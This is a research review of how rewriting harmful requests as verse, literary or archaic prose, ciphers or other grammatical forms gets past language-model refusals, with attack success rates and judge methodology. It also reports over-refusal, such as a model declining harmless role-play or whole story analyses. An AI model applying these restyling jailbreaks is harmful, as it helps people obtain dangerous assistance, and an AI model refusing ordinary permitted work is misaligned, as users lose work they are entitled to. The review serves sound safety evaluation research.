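# Unusual writing styles and the limits of safety training in language models

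## How models learn to refuse and why refusals may not carry over

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. This safety training works well on plainly worded English but less well when a user rewrites the same request in verse, archaic prose, dialect or cipher. Many models refuse the plain version and answer the restyled one. A model has high stylistic robustness if its refusals change little when only the style of a request changes.

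Unusual wording also makes models less accurate on ordinary, harmless tasks. A model that cannot understand a harmful request cannot give a useful answer to it, so the danger arises when a model still understands the wording well enough to help but no longer refuses. This gap between understanding and refusal comes from how developers train the models.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

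In pretraining, a model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to reduce a single quantity:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The pretraining loss is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that came next, and nothing in the formula refers to harm. To predict the next line of a sonnet, a court judgment or a Swahili forum post, a model has to learn how each kind of text works, so pretraining teaches it to handle many languages and registers (varieties of language suited to a setting or period). The model also learns whatever toxic language and dangerous knowledge the text contains.

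Models learn to refuse after pretraining, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains them to imitate example answers. For a harmful request, the example answer is a refusal. The loss usually has the same form as in pretraining but counts only the tokens of the answer, as in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training. The study's training mix also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Without them, almost all short requests would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse anything short.

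Next the model learns from comparisons between answers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a separate model of human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, without a scoring model. Developers combine these stages in different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end.

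Few developers publish the sizes of these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage on mathematics, code and similar material used another 100 billion. A further stage on long documents added 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training (SFT and the stages after it) at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text. Safety prompts made up about 4% of the SFT prompts for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Safety scores still rose in the stages after SFT. On the developers' own tests, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and a much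 longer run of reinforcement learning took its successor, Olmo 3.1, to 83.6.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues note in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) that most developers still add safety training after pretraining, and that its effects can fade if later training contains no safety examples. When they moved safety training earlier, to a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the share of harmful requests that the Qwen3-8B base model answered fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. Their tests used direct requests and known attacks, so they do not yet show that earlier training makes refusals hold across writing styles.

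### Two ways for a refusal to fail

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and most later research on restyled requests uses its terms.

Competing objectives arise because training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A prompt can make these goals conflict in a way that favors complying over refusing. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in some kinds of text where it has not learned to refuse them.

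Suppose a bookseller trains an assistant never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The training data consists of thousands of plain questions, such as "Who did it?", each paired with a polite refusal.

- A customer pastes in a plot summary that names the wrong culprit and asks for corrections. The assistant's training to correct errors now pulls against its training to keep the secret. These are competing objectives.
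- Another customer asks "Who did it?" in the English of Chaucer. Pretraining included Chaucer, so the assistant understands the question. The refusal examples included nothing of the kind, so it may simply answer. This is mismatched generalization.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not by themselves fix either problem. The competition is built into the training objective, because a common recipe for safety training penalizes the model for drifting too far from the pretrained version, so some trade-off remains at any size. Making a model larger can even widen the mismatch between its abilities and its safety training. When they put harmful requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them, while the larger GPT-4 could decode them and gave harmful answers to about a third. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as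 the abilities they guard, which they called "safety-capability parity".

These results describe models from the spring of 2023 that developers have since replaced. GPT-4 answered 3% of 32 plainly worded harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered none, but each model answered every request in at least one of 28 altered versions. The more lasting finding is that Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it on that kind of prompt, but also refused a harmless request in the same role-play frame. It seems to have learned to refuse the role-play format rather than the harmful aim.

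The argument's weak point is that nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could see what the safety training contained. Wei and colleagues had to infer from a model's failure that an input lay outside its safety training, and they acknowledged that this confirmation was indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues added another category, lack of robustness, in which safety training covers a kind of request but with too few examples for the model to refuse reliably. This makes the inference harder, because outsiders can't easily tell thin coverage from no coverage.

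Evidence that style alone can mislead a language model predates chatbots. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers, which only sort text into categories. They used three small pretrained models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, each trained further on a single sorting task. They then automatically rewrote test sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets, trying up to 50 times per sentence, until the classifier mislabeled a sentence it had first labeled correctly. This worked on 91–96% of sentences when the task was to tell positive opinions from negative ones, 58–90% when it was to sort news items, and 31–59% when it was to detect hate speech. They suspected that the hate speech classifiers held up better because paraphrasing rarely removes the abusive words they rely on.

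Those percentages overstate the weakness. Human raters checked 200 of the successful rewritings from the opinion test and found that only 49.5% still expressed the original opinion. The classifier's new label may well have been right for many of the others. Tests of restyled requests have the same problem, because if the rewriting changes or blurs a request's aim, answering it is no longer a failure to refuse.

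### Why a literary rewriting can involve both

A harmful request in literary form can cause both failures at once. Its vocabulary and syntax differ from those of the plain requests in safety training, which makes mismatched generalization more likely. If it also asks the model to interpret, translate or comment on a text, the model's training to do such tasks well competes with its training to refuse.

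Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They rewrote harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles and attached an analytical task to each. Across 31 models, the share of requests that received unsafe answers rose from 3.84% to 55.14%. Every rewrite both changed the language and added a task, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. It is less clear whether verse also combines the two. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) meant to change only the form of the requests by turning them into poems, and refusals still fell sharply. But a reader of a metaphorical poem has to work out what is being requested, which is a kind of interpretive task.

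Changing only the grammar of a request gives a cleaner way to separate mismatched generalization from competing objectives. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands as statements, questions, conditionals and other forms, without adding a story or another task. All 16 models they tested, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers more often to at least one of these forms than to the original commands. They argue that the short training after pretraining teaches models to refuse requests in familiar grammatical forms, most often commands. If so, mismatched generalization can weaken refusals even without competing objectives.

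More varied safety examples should reduce failures caused by gaps in what safety training covers, but they will do less when a model detects the harm and still prioritizes the task.

### Counting answers and refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged unsafe:

ASR = number of answers judged unsafe ÷ number of harmful requests sent

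Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests in prose, then the same 100 in a new style, to three imaginary models.

| | ASR, prose | ASR, restyled | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | +18 | 10 |
| Model B | 40% | 58% | +18 | 1.45 |
| Model C | 40% | 80% | +40 | 2 |

Reporting the rates of unsafe answers before and after restyling is more informative than reporting only their ratio or the difference in percentage points. The ratio makes A look far worse than C, although the new style drew 18 more unsafe answers from A and 40 more from C. The difference in points makes A and B look alike, although A still refuses most restyled requests and B refuses fewer than half. The ratio is also unreliable when the starting rate is low. Two answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true ratio for A could be as low as 3 or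 as high as 80. If A had answered no prose requests, the ratio would be undefined. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues describe the rise for the same 1,200 rewritten requests as "up to 18 times" in one place and "up to three times" in another.

The number of tries matters as much. Klerings and colleagues counted a success if any of ten answers was unsafe, because a real attacker can ask again. If the tries were independent, a request that gets an unsafe answer one time in ten would count as a success about 65% of the time. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, changing commands to conditionals raised the attack success rate by 24 points with one answer per request and by 60 points with ten.

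Researchers also have to decide which answers are unsafe. Searching for stock phrases no longer works, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by models from early 2024 but in only 0–4% by early 2026. Most researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that labels each answer. Galisai and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges and had people settle unclear cases. Klerings and colleagues compared their single judge with human labels on 120 answers and found 91.7% agreement. In nine of the ten disagreements, the judge labeled the answer a refusal and the human labeled it compliance, so their attack success rates are more likely too low than too high.

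An answer labeled "unsafe" may be of no use to a criminal. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as unsafe, whatever its quality, but they kept a separate label for unclear outcomes, including cases where the model had not understood the request. A judge with only two labels would normally label those cases "safe", so a model that failed to read a cipher would get the same label as one that refused.

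ASR also doesn't measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero, so careful studies report both measures, often along with a test of general ability. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, a new training schedule cut ASR by 16.5 points and left over-refusal close to zero, while scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

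The fairest way to check for over-refusal of restyled requests is to use benign twins, which are harmless requests with the same wording pattern as harmful ones. A sonnet that asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife could serve as the twin of a sonnet with a dangerous aim. Klerings and colleagues paired their harmful requests with 100 harmless look-alikes and made the same grammatical changes to both sets. When the requests were phrased as commands, Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful ones, but also 25 of the harmless ones. When they were phrased as conditionals, it gave unsafe answers to 24 of the harmful requests and refused only 8 of the harmless ones. Over-refusal fell because the model was less inclined to refuse anything phrased as a conditional, not because it had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

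## Verse, fiction and archaic prose: how far refusals fall

Much of the evidence on literary restyling comes from Icaro Lab, a research group that links Sapienza University of Rome with the company DEXAI. Its two largest studies start from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has 1,200 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 12 categories that include hate speech, privacy violations and weapons of mass destruction. Half of the prompts seem to come from users who know the subject, and half from beginners.

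Both studies found far more unsafe answers after restyling. The share of the rise due to style is harder to determine, because the rewriting also changed other things and judges disagree about which answers are unsafe.

### Twenty poems and 1,200 rewritten prompts

In the adversarial poetry study of November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. The poems asked for help with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with manipulating people, or with letting an AI system escape human control. The team sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, with default safety settings and no follow-up questions.

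On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Poems about cyberattacks drew unsafe answers from 78% of the models on average, compared with 44% for poems about manipulation.

The test used only 20 poems, so each answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave two unsafe answers, a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%. GPT-5 nano gave none, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, so we can't conclude that it is safer than GPT-5. Both GPT-5 models had clearly lower rates than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interval starts at about 83%.

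These intervals are also based on treating the poems as a random sample of harmful verse, but the team wrote them to get past refusals. The team also labels them the "Top 20" prompts in the heading of the results table, so it may have picked the strongest from a larger set.

The 62% figure also lacks a prose rate for comparison. A follow-up from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), shows why one is needed. It tested Qwen3-14B on 20 poems paired with 20 prose requests in the same four subject areas, with the answers labeled by hand. Seven poems (35%) and six prose requests (30%) drew unsafe answers. Twenty pairs are too few to measure the effect of verse well, but the poem rate alone would make that effect look much larger.

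In the larger part of the poetry study, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote all 1,200 AILuminate prompts as verse, and the 25 models answered both the prose and verse versions, about 60,000 answers in total. The average ASR was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse. The table breaks down these averages by provider. Its last column gives the lowest and highest ASR among each provider's models on the 20 handwritten poems.

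| Provider (models) | ASR, prose | ASR, machine-written verse | Change in points | ASR, handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 9.90% | 72.04% | +62.15 | 85–95% |
| Google (3) | 8.86% | 65.76% | +56.91 | 75–100% |
| Qwen (2) | 6.32% | 62.20% | +55.87 | 70–90% |
| Mistral AI (3) | 21.89% | 70.65% | +48.76 | 80–95% |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 6.05% | 52.20% | +46.15 | 75% |
| Meta (2) | 8.32% | 46.51% | +38.19 | 70% |
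| xAI (2) | 11.88% | 34.99% | +23.11 | 35–45% |
| OpenAI (5) | 1.76% | 8.71% | +6.95 | 0–65% |
| Anthropic (3) | 2.11% | 5.24% | +3.12 | 10–45% |

Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers by 62.15 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3.12 points for Anthropic's, although the two providers' rates in prose were within eight points of each other. Even a model with a low rate in prose could have a large increase in verse. Qwen3 Max gave unsafe answers to 2.93% of the prose prompts and 55.44% of the verse prompts. In a test that used only plain prose, it would have ranked close to Claude and GPT-5.

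Rates also varied among models from the same provider. OpenAI's average of 8.71% includes 1.47% for GPT-5 nano and 23.26% for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. In several families, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers, perhaps because they understood less of the verse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose, about 7 (0.60%) compared with about 27 (2.27%). Bisconti and colleagues report this result, but it contradicts their statement that verse weakened refusals in all the models they tested.

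Unsafe answers rose in all 12 categories of harm, by 25 points for sexual content and by 45 points for privacy violations. A rise in every category suggests that the cause is the rewriting rather than the subject. If the rise had appeared in only one or two categories, a natural explanation would have been too little safety training on those subjects.

Chance explains little of this, because with 1,200 prompts the 95% interval for a single model extends at most about three points either way. A more serious limitation is that one model wrote all the verse from one set of instructions. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of producing poems could give different rates.

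### Five prose styles

In April 2026 Galisai and colleagues published the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which extends the approach from verse to five kinds of prose: a cyberpunk story, dense bureaucratic language, a fragmentary text, archaic theological prose and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote AILuminate prompts in each style, and every rewritten prompt also included an analytical task for the model being tested.

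Across the 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original prompts. Rewriting them raised it to 36.83% in the least effective style, memoir, and 64.68% in the most effective, theological prose.

The overall rate for the rewritten prompts is 55.75% in the paper's abstract and a summary table, but 55.14% in the results text. The 31 rates in the table of models average 55.75%, so the lower figure is probably the rate for all answers pooled together. The list of tested models includes GPT-5.4 nano, but the results tables have MiniMax M2.7 in its place. The rates for individual models below come from the results tables.

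Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate on the rewritten prompts, at 9.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 15.6%, GPT-5.4 at 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 81.0%. All five were current in spring 2026, and several came out after the poetry study. If developers had trained newer models to withstand unusual styles in general, most had made little progress by then.

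The averages combine very different harms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers about weapons of mass destruction in any of the five styles, while DeepSeek V3.2 answered 90.7% of those prompts unsafely. Opus 4.6 failed mostly on milder subjects, giving unsafe answers to 34.8% of prompts about financial advice, 31.0% about elections and 29.2% about intellectual property.

This pattern suggests that a developer can make refusals on one grave subject hold across unfamiliar styles without doing so for every subject. A separate filter for weapons content could also explain the pattern, since the researchers tested the models through the providers' public interfaces and could not see what lay behind them. Judging from the percentages, each model received only about 45 weapons prompts, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

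Some labels are also broader than they sound. Galisai and colleagues sort their results by the risk categories in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and their "cyber offence" category consists of intellectual property and privacy violations. Its 56.46% figure therefore does not measure how often models help with hacking.

The cyberpunk style comes from an earlier paper by the same lab, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). It reported an attack success rate of 71.3% for 40 tales across 26 models, but several of its tables list that figure as the rate for the ten most effective tales.

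### What the judges counted as unsafe

In the poetry study, three models judged each answer by majority vote. The rubric counted instructions, technical details and "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, so a model that agreed to help and then wrote something vague or useless could get the same label as one that gave working instructions.

Whether a judge measures refusals or harmful content can reverse a result. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 370 harmful requests without using any literary style. Their judge recorded separately whether the model refused and whether it gave useful harmful content. When the requests became indirect or hypothetical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 61.6%, but the rate at which it gave useful harmful content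 also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. A judge that counted willing engagement as unsafe might well have reported a rise in unsafe answers instead of a fall. The study capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut off harmful details that came late.

Galisai and colleagues used a somewhat narrower rubric, under which a willing answer had to contain useful details to count as unsafe. However, they told their judges to mark doubtful answers as unsafe. This rule cannot explain the whole gap, because it also applied to the original prompts, which scored only 3.84%. It probably widens the gap, though, because a long interpretation of an allegory is harder to judge than a flat refusal of a plain request.

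*ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of harmful requests framed as art criticism, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Five judge models labeled the same answers. For the control requests, the attack success rate was 2.77% under the strictest definition of harm and 45.13% under the loosest. With the art-criticism framing, the rate rose under all five judges, by 5 to 14 percentage points. If the same holds for verse, the direction of the effect is much more reliable than its size.

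The choice of judge also undermines one of the poetry study's comparisons. Bisconti and colleagues concluded that verse shifts models further than MLCommons' own jailbreak techniques, because verse raised the ASR fivefold while those techniques doubled it on AILuminate, from 20.11% to 39.93%. But MLCommons used different judges, and its ASR for unaltered prompts was more than twice the poetry study's. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

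*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025), a critique that proposes tests in Portuguese but runs none, warns of circularity because language models both wrote the verse and judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the prompts, answered them as one of the 25 models tested, and helped judge the answers. The other two judges also labeled their own answers. Queiroz adds that outsiders cannot check the poems because the team has kept them private for safety reasons.

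Bisconti and colleagues partly address this by having five people label 600 of the answers, which produced 2,100 labels. The team reports strong agreement between these people and the judges. The 600 answers are about 1% of the total, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 5%.

The follow-up by Sorokoletova and colleagues gives a better answer. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,197 AILuminate prompts and 1,200 verse versions, used the same three judges, and then had people check the label on every answer. The attack success rate (ASR) was 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse, a gap almost as wide as the gaps for the two Llama 4 models in the first study. Mislabeling by the judges is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

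Human checks do not establish how dangerous the answers were. In the first study, the annotators followed the same rubric as the judges, so they too would have counted a willing but useless answer as unsafe. It would be better to have specialists assess whether each answer gives a would-be attacker something that an ordinary web search would not.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that their rates are probably too low, because they judged conservatively. Their paper also notes that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the rates too high. In eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Piercosma Bisconti said the results might also be understated because "we are bad poets". His co-author Federico Pierucci made the same suggestion in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW. Better poets might find more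 effective wording, but they might also write verse so dense that the models no longer understand the request.

### Style, disguise and task

Even if every label were right, the rise would not measure the effect of style alone. Bisconti and colleagues say their rewriting changed the form of the prompts but preserved the original request. Sorokoletova and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 turn the AILuminate prompts into verse, and their published instructions told it to mask the request as well. If Bisconti and colleagues used the same instructions, as seems likely, their verse prompts also disguised requests that the prose prompts stated openly.

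A fair comparison would also disguise the prose prompts, because a model might miss a hint at a dangerous substance just as often in ordinary prose. The verse prompts were also 3.3 times as long as the prose ones on average, and length alone could affect how a model weighs the harmful part. When the team altered one poetic device at a time, replacing openly hazardous words seemed to matter more than rhyme.

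Pierucci told DW in December 2025 that the team did not yet know whether verse, rhyme or metaphor contributed most to the fall in refusals. Metaphor is the hardest to separate from disguise because it describes one thing as another. Researchers could test this by comparing poems in regular meter and rhyme that name the dangerous thing outright with plain prose that uses the same metaphors as the poems that disguise it.

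Rewording a request without disguise or verse seems to have a much smaller effect on average. Zhou and colleagues compared their 370 original requests with paraphrases, Chinese translations, mixtures of English and Chinese, and indirect questions. Across five models from 2024 and 2025, the average share of answers with useful harmful content was between 8% and 13% for every version. They compared the original with each type of rewording on each model, and only six of these 20 comparisons showed a clear difference. Five were falls, and the other was a rise from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini in Chinese.

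Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paraphrasing barely changed its rate, from 14.9% to 14.3%, while verse raised it from 10.15% to 66.73% in the poetry study. The studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Something in the verse prompts affected the model far more than ordinary rewording did.

Many individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that got a safe answer in the original wording got an unsafe one in at least one other version. Random variation does not explain this. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with the settings that make answers most predictable, and no answer changed from safe to unsafe.

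Responses to harmless requests also varied with wording. For between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts that a model had answered in the original wording, it refused at least one other version. So rewording can change which requests a model refuses without much changing how often it refuses overall.

A different complication with the humanities prompts is that they set an analytical task, and the type of request can matter a great deal even when the subject stays the same. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) turned 32 requests to carry out misconduct into questions about whether the action was acceptable, and refusals by eight models rose from 52% to 88%. That 36-point rise is about as large as the average effect of verse in the poetry study, though in the opposite direction, and it required no unusual style.

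To separate the effect of style from that of the task, testers would need four versions of each request: plain and literary, each with and without the task. Galisai and colleagues report results only for the plain request without the task and the literary version with it. Suppose the plain request with the task succeeded 45% of the time and the literary version without it succeeded 10% of the time. Most of the weakness would then come from the task, and training on more varied styles would do little to fix it. If the rates were reversed, training on more varied styles would be the obvious remedy.

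Five models appear under the same name in both Icaro Lab studies, and their results offer a hint.

| Model | Prose (poetry study) | Machine-written verse | Handwritten poems | Humanities prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | 10% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | 50% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.88% | 23.26% | 65% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14% | 43.44% | 70% | 63.6% |
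| Llama 4 Scout | 11.52% | 49.61% | 70% | 61.5% |

All five models gave more unsafe answers to the humanities prompts than to the machine-written verse. The increase was 12 points for Llama 4 Scout and 47 points for gpt-oss-120b, which had given relatively few unsafe answers to the verse. This is what one would expect if the analytical task gives models a competing objective that weakens refusals, even in models that resist unusual wording alone. But the second study also used different styles, two new judges and the rule about doubtful answers, and any of these could account for part of the increase.

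The handwritten poems complicate this reading because they scored 50% on gpt-oss-120b, nearly as high as the humanities prompts, without a separate analytical task. They may have worked better than the machine-written verse because people wrote them with more skill, or because they covered different harms. Without a prose version of the same 20 requests, nobody can tell whether the model was simply more willing to answer those requests.

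Claude Haiku 4.5's low score of 0.60% could mean that it recognized harmful aims in verse, or that it declined most verse that looked odd. Testing harmless poems with similar wording would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports results for such poems.

The paper on cyberpunk tales gives some reason to suspect that the second explanation is right. It reports that even the most resistant models rarely pointed out the harmful content in a tale. They usually declined the whole analysis in general terms or gave a minimal reply. A model that responds this way might also refuse a student who asks for help with an ordinary story.

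### Archaic wording by itself

Theological prose had the highest ASR of the five humanities styles, but this does not establish that archaic language is especially good at getting past refusals, because each style came with its own analytical task. The task used with theological prose may have drawn out more detail than the one used with the memoir. The memoir's lower score could also reflect a task that seldom leads to usable instructions.

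In *Obscure but Effective*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests in classical Chinese could get past the refusals of six widely used models. They argue that this happens because developers have built safeguards around modern languages. They point out that a lack of training text, a common explanation for weak refusals in little-used languages, cannot be the whole cause here, because a vast body of classical Chinese writing survives and models understand it well.

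This closely fits mismatched generalization, which probably applies to archaic English too. But the Chinese prompts differed from plain requests in more than their language, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what archaic wording does on its own.

Qi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of style in their experiments with text classifiers, because they rewrote the text without adding a task. But many of their rewritings also changed the meaning.

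A direct test of current chatbots would compare the same request in modern and archaic prose, with both versions equally long, naming the dangerous thing equally plainly, and asking for the same kind of answer. It would also include harmless requests in both styles, to show whether a model refuses the archaic version because it has understood the request or only because of the style.

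## Ciphers and unfamiliar wording: the loss of accuracy

The loss of accuracy on unusual wording is a nuisance for most users, but it also limits the harm when a model fails to refuse. The danger of a style therefore depends on whether refusals fall faster than accuracy.

### Ordinary questions in other words

Even a plain paraphrase lowers accuracy. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 600 school science questions, both as written and as paraphrased by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrased questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with 34 models and about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, each paraphrased five times. Scores again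 fell significantly, although the models kept roughly the same ranking.

Memorization may explain part of these drops in accuracy. If the original questions appeared in the pretraining text, a model may have recognized them, and paraphrasing removes that advantage. Some of Navarro Carranza's paraphrases also added or dropped information, so a few answers marked wrong may have been reasonable answers to the altered question.

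Comparing rewordings with each other avoids much of the memory problem. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (July 2025), Truong, Fogliato and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions in the voices of 1,200 imagined people. They made 12 versions of each of 100 characters by adding a detail such as age, education or native language. An automatic check removed rewordings that had lost information needed for the answer. Ten open models then answered reading comprehension and everyday common-sense questions and attempted data science programming tasks.

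The gap between the best and worst quarters of the personas was 20, 11 and 28 on the three benchmarks. The paper calls these figures percentage points, but they look more like relative differences. In its example, Qwen3-32B fell from 18% to 12% on the programming tasks, which is six points or a third of its score, and from 78% to 73% on common sense.

Accuracy was lowest for styles with simple sentences, a middle-school reading level and many expressions of doubt, and highest for those that read like academic or technical prose. Fourteen personas ranked in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them were described as "less than high school-educated". So wording that people find easy can still be hard for a model. A language model invented all these styles, though, and Truong and colleagues warn that they do not show how real people in those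 groups write.

Heavier rewriting reduced accuracy more. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, to look like queries to a bank's customer assistant. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 71.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 81.4% to 67.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Three other models lost between 12.6 and 14.4 points. A judge model classified 98.55% of the rewritten questions in the wider study as keeping their content, so altered meaning probably explains little of the loss. The added banking context may explain more of it than the sentence style does.

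Systems that search for documents before answering are even more fragile. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, April 2025) made search questions less formal, harder to read, more polite or less grammatical, and tested nine models with two search tools. In the worst case, with informal wording, a standard measure of whether the top five results contain the answer fell from 0.25 to about 0.15, a relative drop of 40.41%.

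Much of the loss of accuracy came from the search step. On one set of questions about people and things, rewording cut accuracy by an average of 22.53% when the models used retrieved documents and by 10.78% when they answered from memory. Informal wording made almost no difference when the models answered from memory. Accuracy fell most when questions were translated into Afrikaans and back, which sometimes garbled the name the search depended on. In one published example, the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey".

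None of these five studies used verse or archaic prose. They show that ordinary changes of wording can lower a model's accuracy by several points, and sometimes by more than ten, but the drop for a sonnet could be larger or smaller. Testing models on MMLU questions rewritten as verse would measure that drop directly, since every question has a known answer.

### Why rare ciphers are hard to read

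Ciphers show the loss of accuracy most clearly because an enciphered message has exactly one correct reading. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Someone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 2 in the same way, whatever the message says. A language model's accuracy, however, depends on both the size of the shift and the content of the message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from how pretraining works and then confirmed it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

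The researchers expected models to do better with common ciphers because pretraining contains more examples of them. The 13-place shift, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, is about 60 times as common online as the 2-place shift. Both models decoded the 13-place shift much more accurately than the 2-place shift. The same pattern appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual version of Pig Latin and 23% into a rare variant.

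They also expected models to do better when the hidden message was a likely sentence. To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with less likely ones, giving sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to make the sentences less likely still. The cipher was the same throughout, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

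Bayes' rule shows why the message matters. A model looks for the most probable message given the enciphered text, and that probability is proportional to a product:

P(message | enciphered text) ∝ P(enciphered text | message) × P(message)

P(enciphered text | message) measures how well a candidate message fits the letters, and P(message) measures how likely the sentence is in general. For a perfect decoder, only the correct message fits, so the general likelihood of the sentence has no effect. A model has learned the cipher only approximately, so several candidates fit to some degree and likelier sentences have an advantage. If the true message fits ten times better than a false one but is a hundred times less likely as a sentence, the false message is ten times more probable under the model.

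This also explains what the mistakes look like. In one test with a 12-place shift, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The result is fluent English, so a user who did not know the original would have no reason to doubt it. Harmful requests often depend on a rare technical term, which a decoder with this bias would tend to replace with a more common word.

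Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, read ciphers better but keep the bias. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. It decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely. It handled a rare shift about as well as the common one when the messages were likely, but did worse on the rare shift when they were less likely. The rare shift also took far more reasoning tokens, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

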